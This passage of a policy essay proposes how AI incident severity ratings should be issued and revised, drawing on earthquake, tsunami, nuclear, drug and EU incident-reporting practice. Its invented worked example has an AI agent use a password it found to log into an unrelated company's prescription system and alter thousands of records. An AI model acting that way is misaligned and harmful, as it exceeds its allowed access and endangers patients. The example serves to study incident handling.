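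The researchers then tested ranges by randomly varying an article about unemployment on the BBC News website, and 1,531 readers answered questions about it. Readers who saw a rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% considered the figure slightly less certain, but they didn't trust it or the statisticians significantly less. These readers already had a high opinion of the statisticians, so the result may not apply to a source that people distrust.

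Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues extended the research to the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (2021), which reports two studies, the first with 10,519 people. Verbal caveats again reduced trust in the information more than ranges did, but they reduced trust in the source in only one of the studies. Kerr and colleagues advise against replacing a known range with a general statement of uncertainty.

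*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes earlier studies in which 8% to 20% of participants saw ranges as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, while 25% to 49% saw them as a sign of honesty and competence. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range for unemployment, people's reactions hardly changed. The width of the range may matter more for disasters. PAGER's estimate for one earthquake can run from hundreds of deaths to more than 100,000, and readers might reasonably ask what use it is.

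#### When the estimate proves wrong

A caveat should be most useful when later evidence contradicts the estimate. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested this in November 2020 with 328 adults in the UK. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then learned that the most reliable research put its effectiveness closer to 40%.

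The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement, so the caveat did not measurably reduce trust. The new evidence reduced trust in both groups, but the group that had read the confident announcement ended up trusting the representative less (d = 0.34). The caveat helped even though 40% was outside the stated range.

The effect on behaviour is less certain. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further after the confident announcement, but the final difference between the groups was small (d = 0.20) and could have been due to chance. Participants were stating intentions about an imaginary vaccine. The cautious announcement combined a range, an explanation and weaker promises, so the experiment can't show which of these protected trust.

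The contradiction also came from outside research rather than from the representative. People might lose less trust in someone who corrects their own estimate than in someone whom others prove wrong. Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether admitting uncertainty protects forecasters' credibility. Batteux and colleagues cite one study in which people found intelligence forecasters who had admitted uncertainty more credible after a terrorist attack, and another, on geological forecasts, that found no such advantage.

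### Applying the findings to AI incidents

None of these studies tested how people react when an AI company discloses or corrects an incident. The biggest difference from weather forecasting is that an AI developer may have caused the incident it is rating. In their 2023 paper, Burgeno and Joslyn distinguish trust based on a forecaster's past performance from trust based on the forecaster's intentions, and they measured only the first. People don't suspect a weather service of causing or hiding a snowstorm, but when a developer says that an incident was worse than it first reported, they may ask whether it knew all along. A correction could therefore reduce trust in a developer much more than it reduced trust in the forecasters in these experiments.

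The direction of a revision should also matter more. People have good reason to believe an upgrade, because it makes the developer look worse. Since a downgrade is in the developer's interest, outsiders may want independent evidence for it, such as the outside tests that supported OpenSSL's downgrade in 2022. The snow experiments can't show how much such evidence helps, because their forecasters had nothing to gain from a lower forecast.

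People also know from long experience that weather forecasts change, and the students learned the outcome after every decision. Few people have seen a severity rating for an AI incident checked against what happened, so they may find a range or a revision harder to interpret, and a single badly handled case could shape their view of all later ratings. But they also haven't had years of false alarms about AI incidents, so the tornado findings are a poor guide to how they would respond to the first few alerts.

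AI incident ratings also have a different audience. Many first reports go to regulators or to the security staff of affected companies, who can ask for logs and question the developer. These readers may care more about whether they can verify a statement than about how confident it sounds. They are also more likely than the public to find out that a rating was wrong, since most reports to regulators are confidential.

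The advice to give a range instead of a vague caveat probably applies best to AI incidents, because it worked for several unrelated subjects, including migration, which is politically contested. The finding that errors reduce trust more than corrections do is less certain to apply to AI, because it comes from students who judged small changes in snow forecasts. Researchers could test it directly by showing people a revised incident report and randomly varying its source (the responsible company or an independent institute) and whether the severity estimate went up or down.

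## What the cases share and where they differ

Errors seem to reduce trust more than corrections do, which is a reason to rate severity early and revise the rating openly. But earthquake agencies, drug regulators and AI developers work under very different conditions, and a rule that suits one can be dangerous for another.

| | Earthquake losses (PAGER) | Tsunamis (Japan) | Drugs | Software flaws | AI incidents |
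|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first rating | 20–30 minutes | 3 minutes | Up to 15 days for a serious case | Days to weeks after discovery | Days to months after the event |
| Time to a settled rating | Hours to days | 15 minutes to several hours | Two to nine years for a warning, or longer | Days, sometimes years | Weeks to months, if ever |
| Who rates | USGS | Japan Meteorological Agency | Company rates the case, regulator rates the drug | Vendor, sometimes also NIST | Usually the developer |
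| Who may revise | USGS | Japan Meteorological Agency | Both, but a company can't downgrade a patient's report | Each scorer, for its own score | Usually the developer |
| Is the truth ever known? | Deaths mostly, financial losses poorly | Yes, from gauges and surveys | Sometimes, after a large trial | What the flaw allows, usually; the damage, rarely | Often not |
| Do updates reach those who got the first rating? | Mostly | Not reliably | Companies and regulators yes, patients unclear | Not reliably, because copies lag | Mostly unknown |
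| Can people undo early action? | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Usually | Depends on the action |

How much the delay between a first rating and a settled one matters depends on how fast the harm happens. Japan's forecasters need about 12 minutes to get from a first magnitude to a better one. That can be too long for people on a beach near the earthquake, but a rescue team that needs a day to reach a foreign country can easily wait.

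It is harder to establish whether updates reach people, but the 2011 tsunami provides good evidence. Goto (2020), in *Features of Tsunami Evacuation of Organizations and Individuals*, followed one upgraded forecast to a low-lying part of Ishinomaki, Miyagi, where 11% of the residents died. JMA raised its forecast to over 10 m about half an hour before the first wave. The power was out, so many people turned to the radio. An FM station in Sendai broadcast the new height seven minutes after JMA issued it, and the national broadcaster's radio channel did so after 18 minutes. A major Miyagi station never broadcast it, and Ishinomaki's community station was off the air. The city announced the tsunami alert 12 times over loudspeakers, but only 27% of 111 residents in a later survey had heard and understood it.

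Preliminary survey results from Iwate Prefecture, farther north, show that 35% of people heard no warning. Those who heard a forecast wave height most often remembered 3 m or less, and almost nobody had heard 10 m or more. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *平成23年東日本大震災における避難行動等に関する面接調査（住民）分析結果* (2011) covers interviews with 870 evacuees, of whom 42% had seen or heard the major tsunami warning. The Japan Meteorological Agency broke down the answers of that 42%. In Iwate, where the first forecast was 3 m, 10% had thought they did not need to evacuate for a wave of the height they heard. In Miyagi, where the first forecast was 6 m, 3% had thought so. The interviewers could talk only to survivors, so the real shares may have been higher.

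A mistaken high rating does less damage if people can undo what they did because of it. JMA's false magnitude 9.9 alert in October 2026 set off millions of phones, according to CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026). The alert forecast shaking of up to 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale, but the strongest shaking recorded was 1. JMA cancelled it after eight minutes. The main harm that Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reports is a temporary disruption to trains. By contrast, a smoker who avoided varenicline because of its boxed warning can't undo the extra years of smoking.

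### When to start high and when to start low

Wald and colleagues prefer PAGER's first estimates to err on the low side, while JMA starts high when it suspects a giant earthquake. Both can be right, because their audiences lose different amounts by waiting. Consider someone who acts on a high rating but not on a low one, and let

- p be the probability that the incident is severe
- B be the net benefit of acting at once if it is severe (the harm prevented minus the cost of acting)
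- N be the cost of acting needlessly, after any savings from a prompt downgrade
- a be the chance that an upgrade reaches this person
- d be the share of B that disappears during the delay before the upgrade

A high start wastes N if the incident turns out to be mild, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × N. A low start costs nothing in that case. If the incident is severe, a person who starts with a low rating gets the upgrade with probability a and then still gains (1 − d) × B. On average this person gains a × (1 − d) × B instead of B. The share of the benefit that a low start gives up is therefore

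w = 1 − a × (1 − d)

and a high start is better when

p × w × B > (1 − p) × N

which is the same as

p > N / (N + w × B)

If upgrades never arrive, w is 1 and the condition becomes the earlier rule p > C/L. If they always arrive before the delay does any harm, w is 0 and there is never a reason to start high.

The table shows one worked case for each agency. The aid organisation's figures are invented and are given as multiples of the cost of one needless mobilisation.

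| | Aid organisation using PAGER | Resident of a low-lying coast in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of acting at once, B | 20 units | 38,500 hours of life |
| Cost of acting needlessly, N | 1 unit | 5 hours |
| Chance that an upgrade arrives, a | 98% | 40% |
| Share of benefit lost to delay, d | 2% | 50% |
| Share given up by a low start, w | 4% | 80% |
| Start high if p is above | 56% | About 1 in 6,000 |

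Suppose there is a 30% chance that the earthquake is a major disaster. For the aid organisation, a low start has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.04 × 20 = 0.24 units and a high start has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so starting low is better. But if the upgrade took so long that half the benefit were gone, w would rise to 51% and the threshold would fall to 9%. The organisation should then start high. Wald, Jaiswal and colleagues, who developed PAGER, warn in *Earthquake impact scale* (2011) that waiting for highly accurate loss estimates may increase the losses.

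The resident's benefit is calculated from the 11% death rate in Goto's part of Ishinomaki. Someone with 40 years left to live has about 350,000 hours, and 11% of that is 38,500. This is probably too low for a person who stays, because the 11% covers everyone, including those who left in time. The time lost to a needless evacuation is harder to estimate. Hiroaki Yoshii of Tokyo Keizai University puts it at about ten minutes, so someone who evacuates 10 to 20 times in a century spends at most 200 minutes to survive the one great tsunami. That assumes people quickly learn that no wave is coming. In July 2025 JMA's last warnings stayed in force until the evening, so five hours seems a safer figure.

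With a 1% chance of a tsunami like the one in 2011, this resident loses an average of 308 hours of life if the first estimate is low and five hours if it is high. JMA says it starts high because a second warning may not get through, but it matters more that the resident loses so little by walking uphill. Even if upgrades were as fast and reliable for the resident as for the aid organisation, the resident should still evacuate at a probability of about 1 in 300.

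JMA does not issue a worst-case warning after every strong offshore earthquake, although such low thresholds, taken literally, would almost always justify one. A planning document from the Cabinet Office of Japan reserves the worst-case assumption for earthquakes whose magnitude may have been underestimated. It says that warnings for earthquakes from the upper 6s to nearly 8 have rarely underestimated the tsunami, and that these more frequent warnings should be accurate. The condition ignores how a false alarm may affect people's response to the next warning, and this policy partly makes up for that.

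N also grows with the time it takes to withdraw a mistaken rating. A needless evacuation lasts hours, whereas varenicline's boxed warning lasted for years. A regulator that gives a drug a high initial severity rating because the precaution seems minor may be overlooking most of the years the warning could stay in place.

### Revisions should not be predictable

If an agency's first severity estimates are always too low, its users will learn to expect upward revisions. Governments often revise economic statistics, so economists have a test for whether revisions are predictable.

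In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) examined whether revisions to estimates of US gross national product, the total output of the economy, came from "news" or "noise". They studied the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982 and found that the revisions were large. If the estimate published 15 days after a quarter showed no growth, one could be only 80% confident that the final annual growth rate would lie between −2.8% and +2.8%.

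When a revision corrects noise, the first estimate was the final figure plus a measurement error. An unusually high estimate probably contains an upward error, so we can predict from the estimate itself that it will tend to come down. When a revision reflects news, the first estimate made the best use of everything known at the time, so only new facts can change it, and nobody can predict in which direction.

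Measurement error also makes early figures vary more than final ones, while a good forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts. In current dollars, the standard deviation of growth rose from 4.0 percentage points in the earliest estimates to 5.7 in the final ones, which suggests that the revisions reflected news rather than measurement error. Earlier estimates, interest rates and share prices were also little help in predicting the revisions. The one clear exception was a small revision between 45 and 75 days after the quarter, which tended to be upward. Mankiw and Shapiro caution that the small sample could hide other patterns.

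For a provisional severity estimate, the test is

expected value of (later rating − first rating), given what was known at the time of the first = 0

This test checks whether revisions usually go in the same direction, regardless of their size. It works best on an estimated number or probability, rather than a severity rating, because a rating at the bottom of the scale can only move up. For PAGER, the probability that the USGS gives today for a red-level disaster should equal the average of the probabilities it might give tomorrow.

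Across PAGER's 16 scored alerts from 2010–2011, the errors in the first levels cancel out, but the final levels were five steps too high in total (six alerts were one step too high and one was one step too low). The revisions must therefore have raised the levels by a net five steps, even though the first levels were right on average. Someone who saw only the upgrades would have wrongly concluded that PAGER started too low.

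This may be chance, since at least six of seven errors would fall on the same side one time in eight even if both directions were equally likely. The way the reviewers selected the 16 alerts may also have skewed the result. Still, the result is a good reason to compare first ratings with actual outcomes wherever possible, not just with later ratings.

PAGER's late updates fail the test more clearly, because they ignore reported deaths. In the weeks after the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye, anyone who read the news could predict whether an honest revision would go up or down. Wald and colleagues recognise that PAGER's models remain uninformed by such observations even as the observations accumulate.

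Japan's fast magnitude fails for a different reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four out of five readings of 7.9 come from real magnitude 7.9 earthquakes and the fifth from a magnitude 9.0. The average true magnitude behind such a reading is 0.8 × 7.9 + 0.2 × 9.0 = 8.12, so the expected revision is +0.22. The gap is much larger in energy. A 9.0 releases about 45 times as much energy as a 7.9, so the average energy is nearly ten times what the reading implies. Giant earthquakes are so rare that the error would hardly show across all earthquakes. The test reveals it only when applied to readings near 8, which is why the words "given what was known" are essential.

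Publishing 8.12 would fit the formula but not be useful, because neither kind of earthquake in the example has that magnitude. A forecaster should instead give both possibilities with their probabilities. The estimate is then unbiased, and the forecaster can still issue the alert at whatever probability suits its recipients. JMA similarly uses "huge" to urge evacuation based on a possible worst case. If people read the word as a height forecast, its revisions would be predictably downward.

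### Why few AI regimes could run the test

Testing AI severity ratings requires a first rating, a later one on the same scale, and a dated record of what the rater knew at each point. The EU and state laws have no graded severity scale. California's amendments are optional, so they may leave out many upgrades. MIT's plan to re-rate every incident would mix changes in method with changes in evidence. Among the AI cases, the EU code of practice comes closest, because the AI Office could itself rate the updates a company sends every four weeks. Drug regulators and NIST are better placed to test their ratings because their databases keep a dated history of changes.

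The cases are also too few to show whether a developer upgrades ratings more often than it downgrades them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures of summer 2026 include two revised ratings. If 70% of a developer's revisions were upgrades, an analyst would need about 47 revised ratings to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split at the usual 5% significance level.

A developer could also pass the test with inaccurate estimates. Its average revision will be zero if it never revises anything, and its revisions won't reveal a mistake that it repeats in every update. The test therefore needs a final rating from someone else, or at least a reliable count of the harm.

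### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Seismometers record an earthquake regardless of anyone's wishes, whereas much of the evidence about an AI incident is in logs that the developer controls. Some of that evidence is the model's own written reasoning, which misled Anthropic in July 2026. Seismologists also know why a fast magnitude estimate saturates, so they can tell from the reading when to distrust it. No comparable theory explains how first ratings of AI incidents go wrong, so raters have to learn from past cases.

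Even for earthquakes, there are few past cases of the worst events to learn from. By 2012 Wald and colleagues had shaking maps for nearly 8,000 past earthquakes, and Jaiswal puts PAGER's current output at about 650 alerts a year, but only about three a year end at red. For a new kind of AI incident, p is mostly a guess. The condition for starting high is still useful if the rater first works out the threshold and then considers whether p could plausibly be on the other side of it. The Japanese resident doesn't need to know whether the chance of a great tsunami is 1% or 50%, because both are far above the threshold, but the aid organisation would have to know whether p was 40% or 70%, because its threshold lies between the two.

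A developer that rates its own incident may face fines and lawsuits, whereas the USGS rates earthquakes it didn't cause. Mankiw and Shapiro describe a milder conflict at the Federal Reserve, which both estimates the US money supply and controls it. The Fed's first figures behaved like noise, and Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that this double role may have made it reluctant to use judgement in its estimates. An AI developer could be reluctant for a similar reason and report only confirmed victims, to avoid accusations of spin. That count would nearly always rise later. Caution and self-interest can therefore produce the same low first rating, and the pattern of revisions won't show which was responsible.

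Some AI harm also has no clear beginning. The delay in the condition above runs from the start of the event, which is known to the second for an earthquake but doesn't exist as a single moment for psychological harm that builds up among millions of chatbot users. Rofecoxib is a closer parallel, because its harm was visible only as a higher rate of heart attacks than in a comparison group. Harm that keeps growing also complicates the test, since an upgrade may reflect that growth rather than a mistake in the earlier estimate.

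## A procedure for revising AI severity ratings, with a worked example

AI incident laws have no proper procedure for changing a severity rating, but rules in other fields do. Nuclear regulators issue ratings they call provisional. EU financial firms can withdraw the label "major" from an incident, and EU network operators assess severity between a first warning and a final report. We can adapt most of an AI procedure from these rules and from the practice of earthquake, tsunami and drug agencies.

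### Fukushima's three ratings

Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs up to Level 7, to tell the public how serious a nuclear accident is. When an accident's consequences take time to establish, "a provisional rating should be given" and a final one later, according to the scale's manual, as quoted in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014).

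The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power plant followed the tsunami of 11 March 2011. NISA, the nuclear regulator, provisionally rated the accident Level 4 on 12 March, Level 5 on 18 March and Level 7 on 12 April. METI's notice of the last change, *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), describes the rating as "temporarily assessed" and leaves the official rating to an expert subcommittee. IAEA (2011) confirmed the same day that the rating was provisional.

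The rise to Level 7 was based on two estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped. NISA analyzed the reactors and estimated 370,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity). The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body, worked backwards from radiation readings and estimated 630,000. Level 7 starts at several tens of thousands, so both methods gave the same level, although one estimate was 1.7 times the other. Chernobyl, the only earlier Level 7 accident, has the same rating even though it released much more, about 5.2 million terabecquerels.

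The public got conflicting explanations for the move to Level 7. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributes it to new data, not to any change at the plant. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan made the same point in its *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* because it expected many people to misunderstand the news. But World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) gives the "ongoing radiological release" as the reason. NISA had also started rating three reactors as a single event, after previously giving each its own Level 5 rating, according to NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased to Level 7*. From the headline alone, readers couldn't tell whether the accident had grown, the data had improved or the regulator had started rating the reactors together.

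The IAEA later worked out what the authorities could have said in the first days. The loss of cooling alone justified Level 3. Fuel damage might have justified a rating as high as Level 5, and a radioactive release as high as Level 7, but nobody could measure either yet. For such cases the IAEA suggests saying "at least Level 3", which is accurate. However, people may remember the minimum as the estimate, much as people on the Japanese coast remembered a 3 m tsunami forecast. The IAEA also accepts a range, which avoids this problem.

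Its guidance asks authorities to explain whether a revision reflects a change in the accident, new information or a refined calculation. It also warns, based on regulators' experience, that too many changes, up or down, hurt the scale's credibility. The experiments with snow forecasts found that errors reduced trust more than changes did, but they tested one change at a time, so they don't show how people would react to five.

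INES ratings also play no part in deciding whom to evacuate. The IAEA wants authorities to base those decisions on conditions at the plant, the weather and the population nearby, without waiting for a rating.

### Reclassification and deadlines in EU law

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report "major" computer incidents. Gomez and colleagues list some of the thresholds: more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of over 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, or a financial impact above €100,000. A firm can check most of these against its own records.

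The first notice is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm learns of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours and a final report within another month. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025), firms give estimates where they lack exact figures, mark key numbers as actual or estimated, and update earlier answers in each new report. The form also has an option for a "major incident reclassified as non-major".

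A firm may reclassify an incident this way only if it "at no time fulfilled" the criteria. Firms can therefore correct mistakes, but a bank can't reclassify an outage that crossed the threshold just because it repaired the outage quickly. The rule's weakness is that the firm makes the decision itself and then notifies the authority.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents. The authorities excluded roughly 600 others, about 15% of those firms had notified, because they had no final report by 5 February 2026 and some might still prove non-major. The authorities published no count of reclassified incidents, so outsiders can't tell how often the first classification was too high.

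The European Union's network security directive, NIS2, requires operators in fields such as energy, transport and health to send an "early warning" within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Within 72 hours they must send "an initial assessment", including severity and impact. A final report is due a month after that. If the incident is still going on at that point, they send a progress report instead, and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. A developer whose AI has caused trouble in somebody else's system may still know very little after 72 hours, which is a good reason to let it give its severity estimate as probabilities.

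### A proposal for AI incidents

The procedure below is a proposal. Each part has a precedent, but nobody has tested the parts together.

| Part | Proposed rule | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | A probability for each severity level | PAGER's histogram |
| Worst plausible level | The highest level with at least a 5% chance that the incident reaches or exceeds it | Japan's worst-case tsunami warnings |
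| Reviews | Days 3, 30 and 60, then every four weeks until the rating is final, and sooner after certain events | NIS2 and the EU code of practice |
| Downgrades | Only with an outside reviewer's agreement, while upgrades take effect at once | Drug safety reports |
| Version history | Public and dated, with every old rating and the reason for each change | Apache's security page |
| Corrections | To everyone who received the earlier rating | USGS's cancelled alert of 2020 |
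| Yearly count | First ratings that proved too high, too low or right, with withdrawals counted separately | Reviews of PAGER alerts |

The rating estimates the total harm the incident will turn out to have caused. The headline level is the median estimate, as in PAGER. Demonstrated capability gets a separate rating because it can differ widely from the harm caused. For example, Gomez and colleagues put the actual harm from an exposed database on an AI agent platform at level 2 or 3 and the potential harm at level 4 or 5.

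*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) proposes linking the initial, follow-up and final reports on an incident and marking each piece of information as known, estimated or unknown. This would suit the procedure here because a reader could see, for example, that the number of altered files was known but the number of injured people was estimated.

Four kinds of event would force an early review:

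- someone reports an injury, a new victim or another affected system
- the developer finds that evidence was missing or a method was unreliable
- another organisation publishes a different rating
- someone revises the rating of an incident that the developer used for comparison

The list needs to include outside reports because automatic monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

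The regulator, not the developer, should choose the outside reviewer. The reviewer needs a deadline, perhaps two weeks, or a mistaken high rating could last for years, as varenicline's boxed warning did. If the reviewer disagrees with the developer or misses the deadline, the developer can publish its own lower estimate beside the official one, as software vendors do in the US vulnerability database.

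Each change is recorded with one of four reasons: new information, a faulty method, growth of the incident, or a new interpretation of the criteria. The IAEA's worry about constant changes justifies limiting notifications but not revisions. The public history would record every change, but recipients would get a message only when the headline level, the worst plausible level or the advice changes.

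The yearly count should treat incidents with a common cause as one. When a storage fault stopped the euro area's main payment system for about ten hours in February 2025, each affected firm with a major incident had to report it separately. Counting those reports individually would count one good or bad judgement dozens of times.

### Worked example: an agent alters prescription records

In this invented case, a developer's AI agent is tidying a customer's address lists when it finds a working password for the system of an unrelated company that keeps prescription records for 40 clinics. The agent logs in and changes some of the records. All the numbers and the severity scale are also invented. When the scale's columns give different levels, the higher level applies.

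| Level | Harm to people | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | None | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | Injuries, but none permanent | $1 million to $10 million |
| 4 | One to nine deaths or permanent injuries | $10 million to $100 million |
| 5 | Ten or more deaths or permanent injuries | Over $100 million |

A scale for comparing global risks would be too coarse for this procedure. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, the top level covers more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

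#### Day 0

The developer's monitoring flags the login. Staff cut off the agent and find 212 altered records in the past day's logs. They don't know whether the agent changed any doses, and the older logs are missing. The developer phones the records company and publishes version 1.

| | Day 0 | Day 9 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 30% | 1% | 0% |
| Level 2 | 40% | 9% | 95% |
| Level 3 | 20% | 54% | 4% |
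| Level 4 | 9% | 32% | 1% |
| Level 5 | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Headline level | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Worst plausible level | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Alert: check altered records by hand? | Yes | Yes | No, checks finished |
| Alert: stop using electronic doses? | No | Yes | No, doses restored |

The developer uses the C/L rule to decide whether to send an alert. Checking the altered records by hand would cost the clinics $40,000. If the incident would otherwise reach Level 3 or above, the check would save $2 million on average, including a dollar value for injuries. The check is therefore worthwhile if the probability of reaching Level 3 or above is more than 40,000/2,000,000, or 2%. That probability is 30%, so the developer asks the clinics to check.

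Switching from electronic doses to paper costs $500,000 and saves $4 million if the incident would otherwise reach Level 4 or above, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of that exceeds 12.5%. The probability is 10%, so the clinics keep using the system. They can learn of a higher severity rating by phone within the hour, so they lose little by not assuming the worst at the start.

#### Day 9

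The review on day 3 changes nothing because clinics have had little time to notice an injury. On day 9, the records company recovers the older logs, which show that the agent had been changing records for 11 days before anyone noticed. It altered about 3,400 records, including doses for 180 patients, one of whom is in hospital.

To update the rating, the developer estimates how likely such a report would be at each severity level. Even if nobody had been hurt, an unrelated illness could have prompted one, so the developer sets the likelihood at Level 2 to 5% rather than zero.

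| Level | Probability on day 0 | Chance of this news at that level | Product | Probability on day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% | 2.0% | 9% |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | 12.0% | 54% |
| 4 | 9% | 80% | 7.2% | 32% |
| 5 | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 4% |

The products add up to 22.3%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The chance of Level 4 or above rises from 10% to 36%, well over the 12.5% threshold for switching to paper. An upgrade needs no outside approval, so this notice goes out the same afternoon:

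> This notice (version 3, day 9, 14:00) replaces version 2. Stop using doses from the electronic records. Confirm each dose with the prescribing doctor until the records company tells you that it has restored the records. We have raised our estimate of the harm from Level 2 to Level 3, and our estimate of the chance of Level 4 or above from 10% to 36%. We did so because of new information that our agent changed about 3,400 records over 11 days, not the 212 we had told you about. The changes include doses for 180 patients, one of whom is in hospital. We do not yet know whether a wrong dose is the cause. We will review this estimate by day 30, or sooner if we learn of another injury.

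If no such news had arrived by day 9, the chance of Level 4 or above should have fallen to about 2.6% (2% divided by 77.7%). A developer that reviews its rating only when something happens would have left it at 10%. Reviewing on fixed dates makes the developer account for the absence of news too. The day 0 figure also passes the test for predictable revisions, because 22.3% × 36% + 77.7% × 2.6% comes to the original 10%.

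The upgrade depended on the records company's old logs. If the company had deleted them after a week, the full chain of events would have been lost. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU code under which companies report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable".

#### Days 14 to 60

On day 14 the records company finishes restoring the doses, and the clinics go back to the electronic system. The alert ends but the rating stays at Level 3, because repairing a record doesn't help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose. Gomez and colleagues make the same distinction in their test for irreversible harm, which covers containment, control and the technical state of the system before society's ability to recover.

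At the day 30 review, the developer wants to return the rating to Level 2, since nobody has reported another injury. The outside reviewer, a hospital's patient safety team, refuses because it hasn't yet reached 60 of the 180 patients. Version 4 keeps Level 3 and shows the developer's lower estimate beside it.

By day 60 the team has reached 171 patients and found no injury from a wrong dose. The patient in hospital had received the correct dose, because a pharmacist had noticed the change. If the remaining nine patients resemble the others, and the team started with no idea how common injuries would be, the chance that at least one of the nine was injured is 9/181, or 5%. But they may not, since seriously ill people are less likely to answer the phone. The team therefore searches hospital and death records for the nine before accepting the 5% estimate.

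> This is version 5, issued on day 60 at 10:00, and it replaces version 4. You do not need to do anything. The electronic doses have been safe to use since day 14. We have lowered our estimate of the harm from Level 3 to Level 2 because we have new information. The patient safety team that the regulator appointed has checked the evidence and agrees. The team reached 171 of the 180 patients whose doses our agent changed, and found no injury from a wrong dose. The patient in hospital had received the right dose. The team has not reached the other nine patients, so a 5% chance of Level 3 or above remains. If you think a wrong dose harmed you, please call the team. Versions 1 to 4 are still on this page.

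The developer sends this to the records company, the regulator, all 40 clinics, the patients it can reach and the public databases that copied the earlier rating. It also publishes how many recipients have confirmed receipt.

In the yearly count, the first rating was right because the incident began and ended at Level 2. The day 9 rating proved too high. The switch to paper prevented no known injury and accounted for $500,000 of the incident's $700,000 cost. The switch was still a reasonable decision at 36%, so the count should never serve as a list of bad decisions.

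### Objections

A developer's lawyers would dislike version 1 because, if a patient had died on day 5, the family could have told a court that the developer saw a 10% chance of deaths or permanent injuries and let the clinics keep using the system. NIS2 offers some protection, since "the mere act of notification" doesn't increase an operator's liability. An AI law could go further and bar courts from treating a provisional rating as proof of fault, while leaving the logs and other facts available to victims. US law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, though an independent board has a stronger claim to that protection than a company reporting on itself.

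NIS2 also treats "false or grossly inaccurate information" as a serious infringement. An AI law with a similar penalty would have to make clear that a 10% forecast isn't inaccurate merely because the event didn't happen. Even then, courts in other countries could use the rating, and no law stops customers or investors from reacting to it. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, industry representatives similarly feared that an overly high INES rating for a minor fault would damage public confidence.

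Developers may also start with a low rating to avoid attention. The proposal makes this temptation worse in one respect, because they need someone else's permission to lower a high rating. The IAEA has seen similar pressure at nuclear plants. Operators have more reason to argue for a lower INES rating when they rely more on the ratings to measure their own performance.

The yearly count can show whether a developer persistently underestimates severity. Suppose a developer publishes 40 first ratings and gives each incident a 15% chance of ending at Level 4 or above. About six should end there. If 11 do, the developer's estimates may be too low, or it may have been unlucky. If the probabilities were accurate and independent, 11 or more incidents would reach that level about 3% of the time. But a developer with only four such incidents should expect 0.6 at that level, and two or more would reach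 it by luck 11% of the time. So the objection still holds for small developers, unless a regulator rates a random sample of their incidents itself.

Some of the numbers are too precise. Nobody can distinguish a 9% chance of Level 4 from an 11% chance on the first afternoon. This hardly matters on day 9. If an unrelated illness were four times as likely to produce such a report, raising the Level 2 figure from 5% to 20%, the chance of Level 4 or above would be 28% instead of 36%, and the clinics should still switch to paper. It matters a lot on day 0, because 10% is close to the 12.5% threshold and a slightly more pessimistic rater would have stopped the system. Rounding the probabilities or publishing them as ranges would be more honest, and ranges reduced trust only slightly in the experiments with unemployment figures. But until developers have a track record, close decisions will still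 depend on who makes the estimate.

The burden on small authorities is the hardest problem to solve. The European Supervisory Authorities had support from national regulators and a reporting system that banks had used in an earlier form since 2018, but still lacked final reports for about 15% of incidents. They plan to help national regulators follow up on overdue cases. Much of the work came from incidents with little effect on customers, since almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside AI companies, where staff must check many automatic alerts.

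An authority could limit the full procedure to incidents with a worst plausible level of 3 or above, and accept a single short report for the rest. If 60 of 200 incidents a year qualified, five versions of each would come to 300 documents instead of 1,000. Software could check that each version has its dates, reasons and probabilities, leaving staff to read the first versions and the changes of level. If 20 incidents needed a downgrade and each took a reviewer three days, the reviews would take 60 working days. A large regulator could manage this, but an authority with two or three staff would have to borrow reviewers from another country or charge developers for them. Both would also have to check a sample of the short reports, in case developers put the worst plausible level at 2 to avoid the full procedure.
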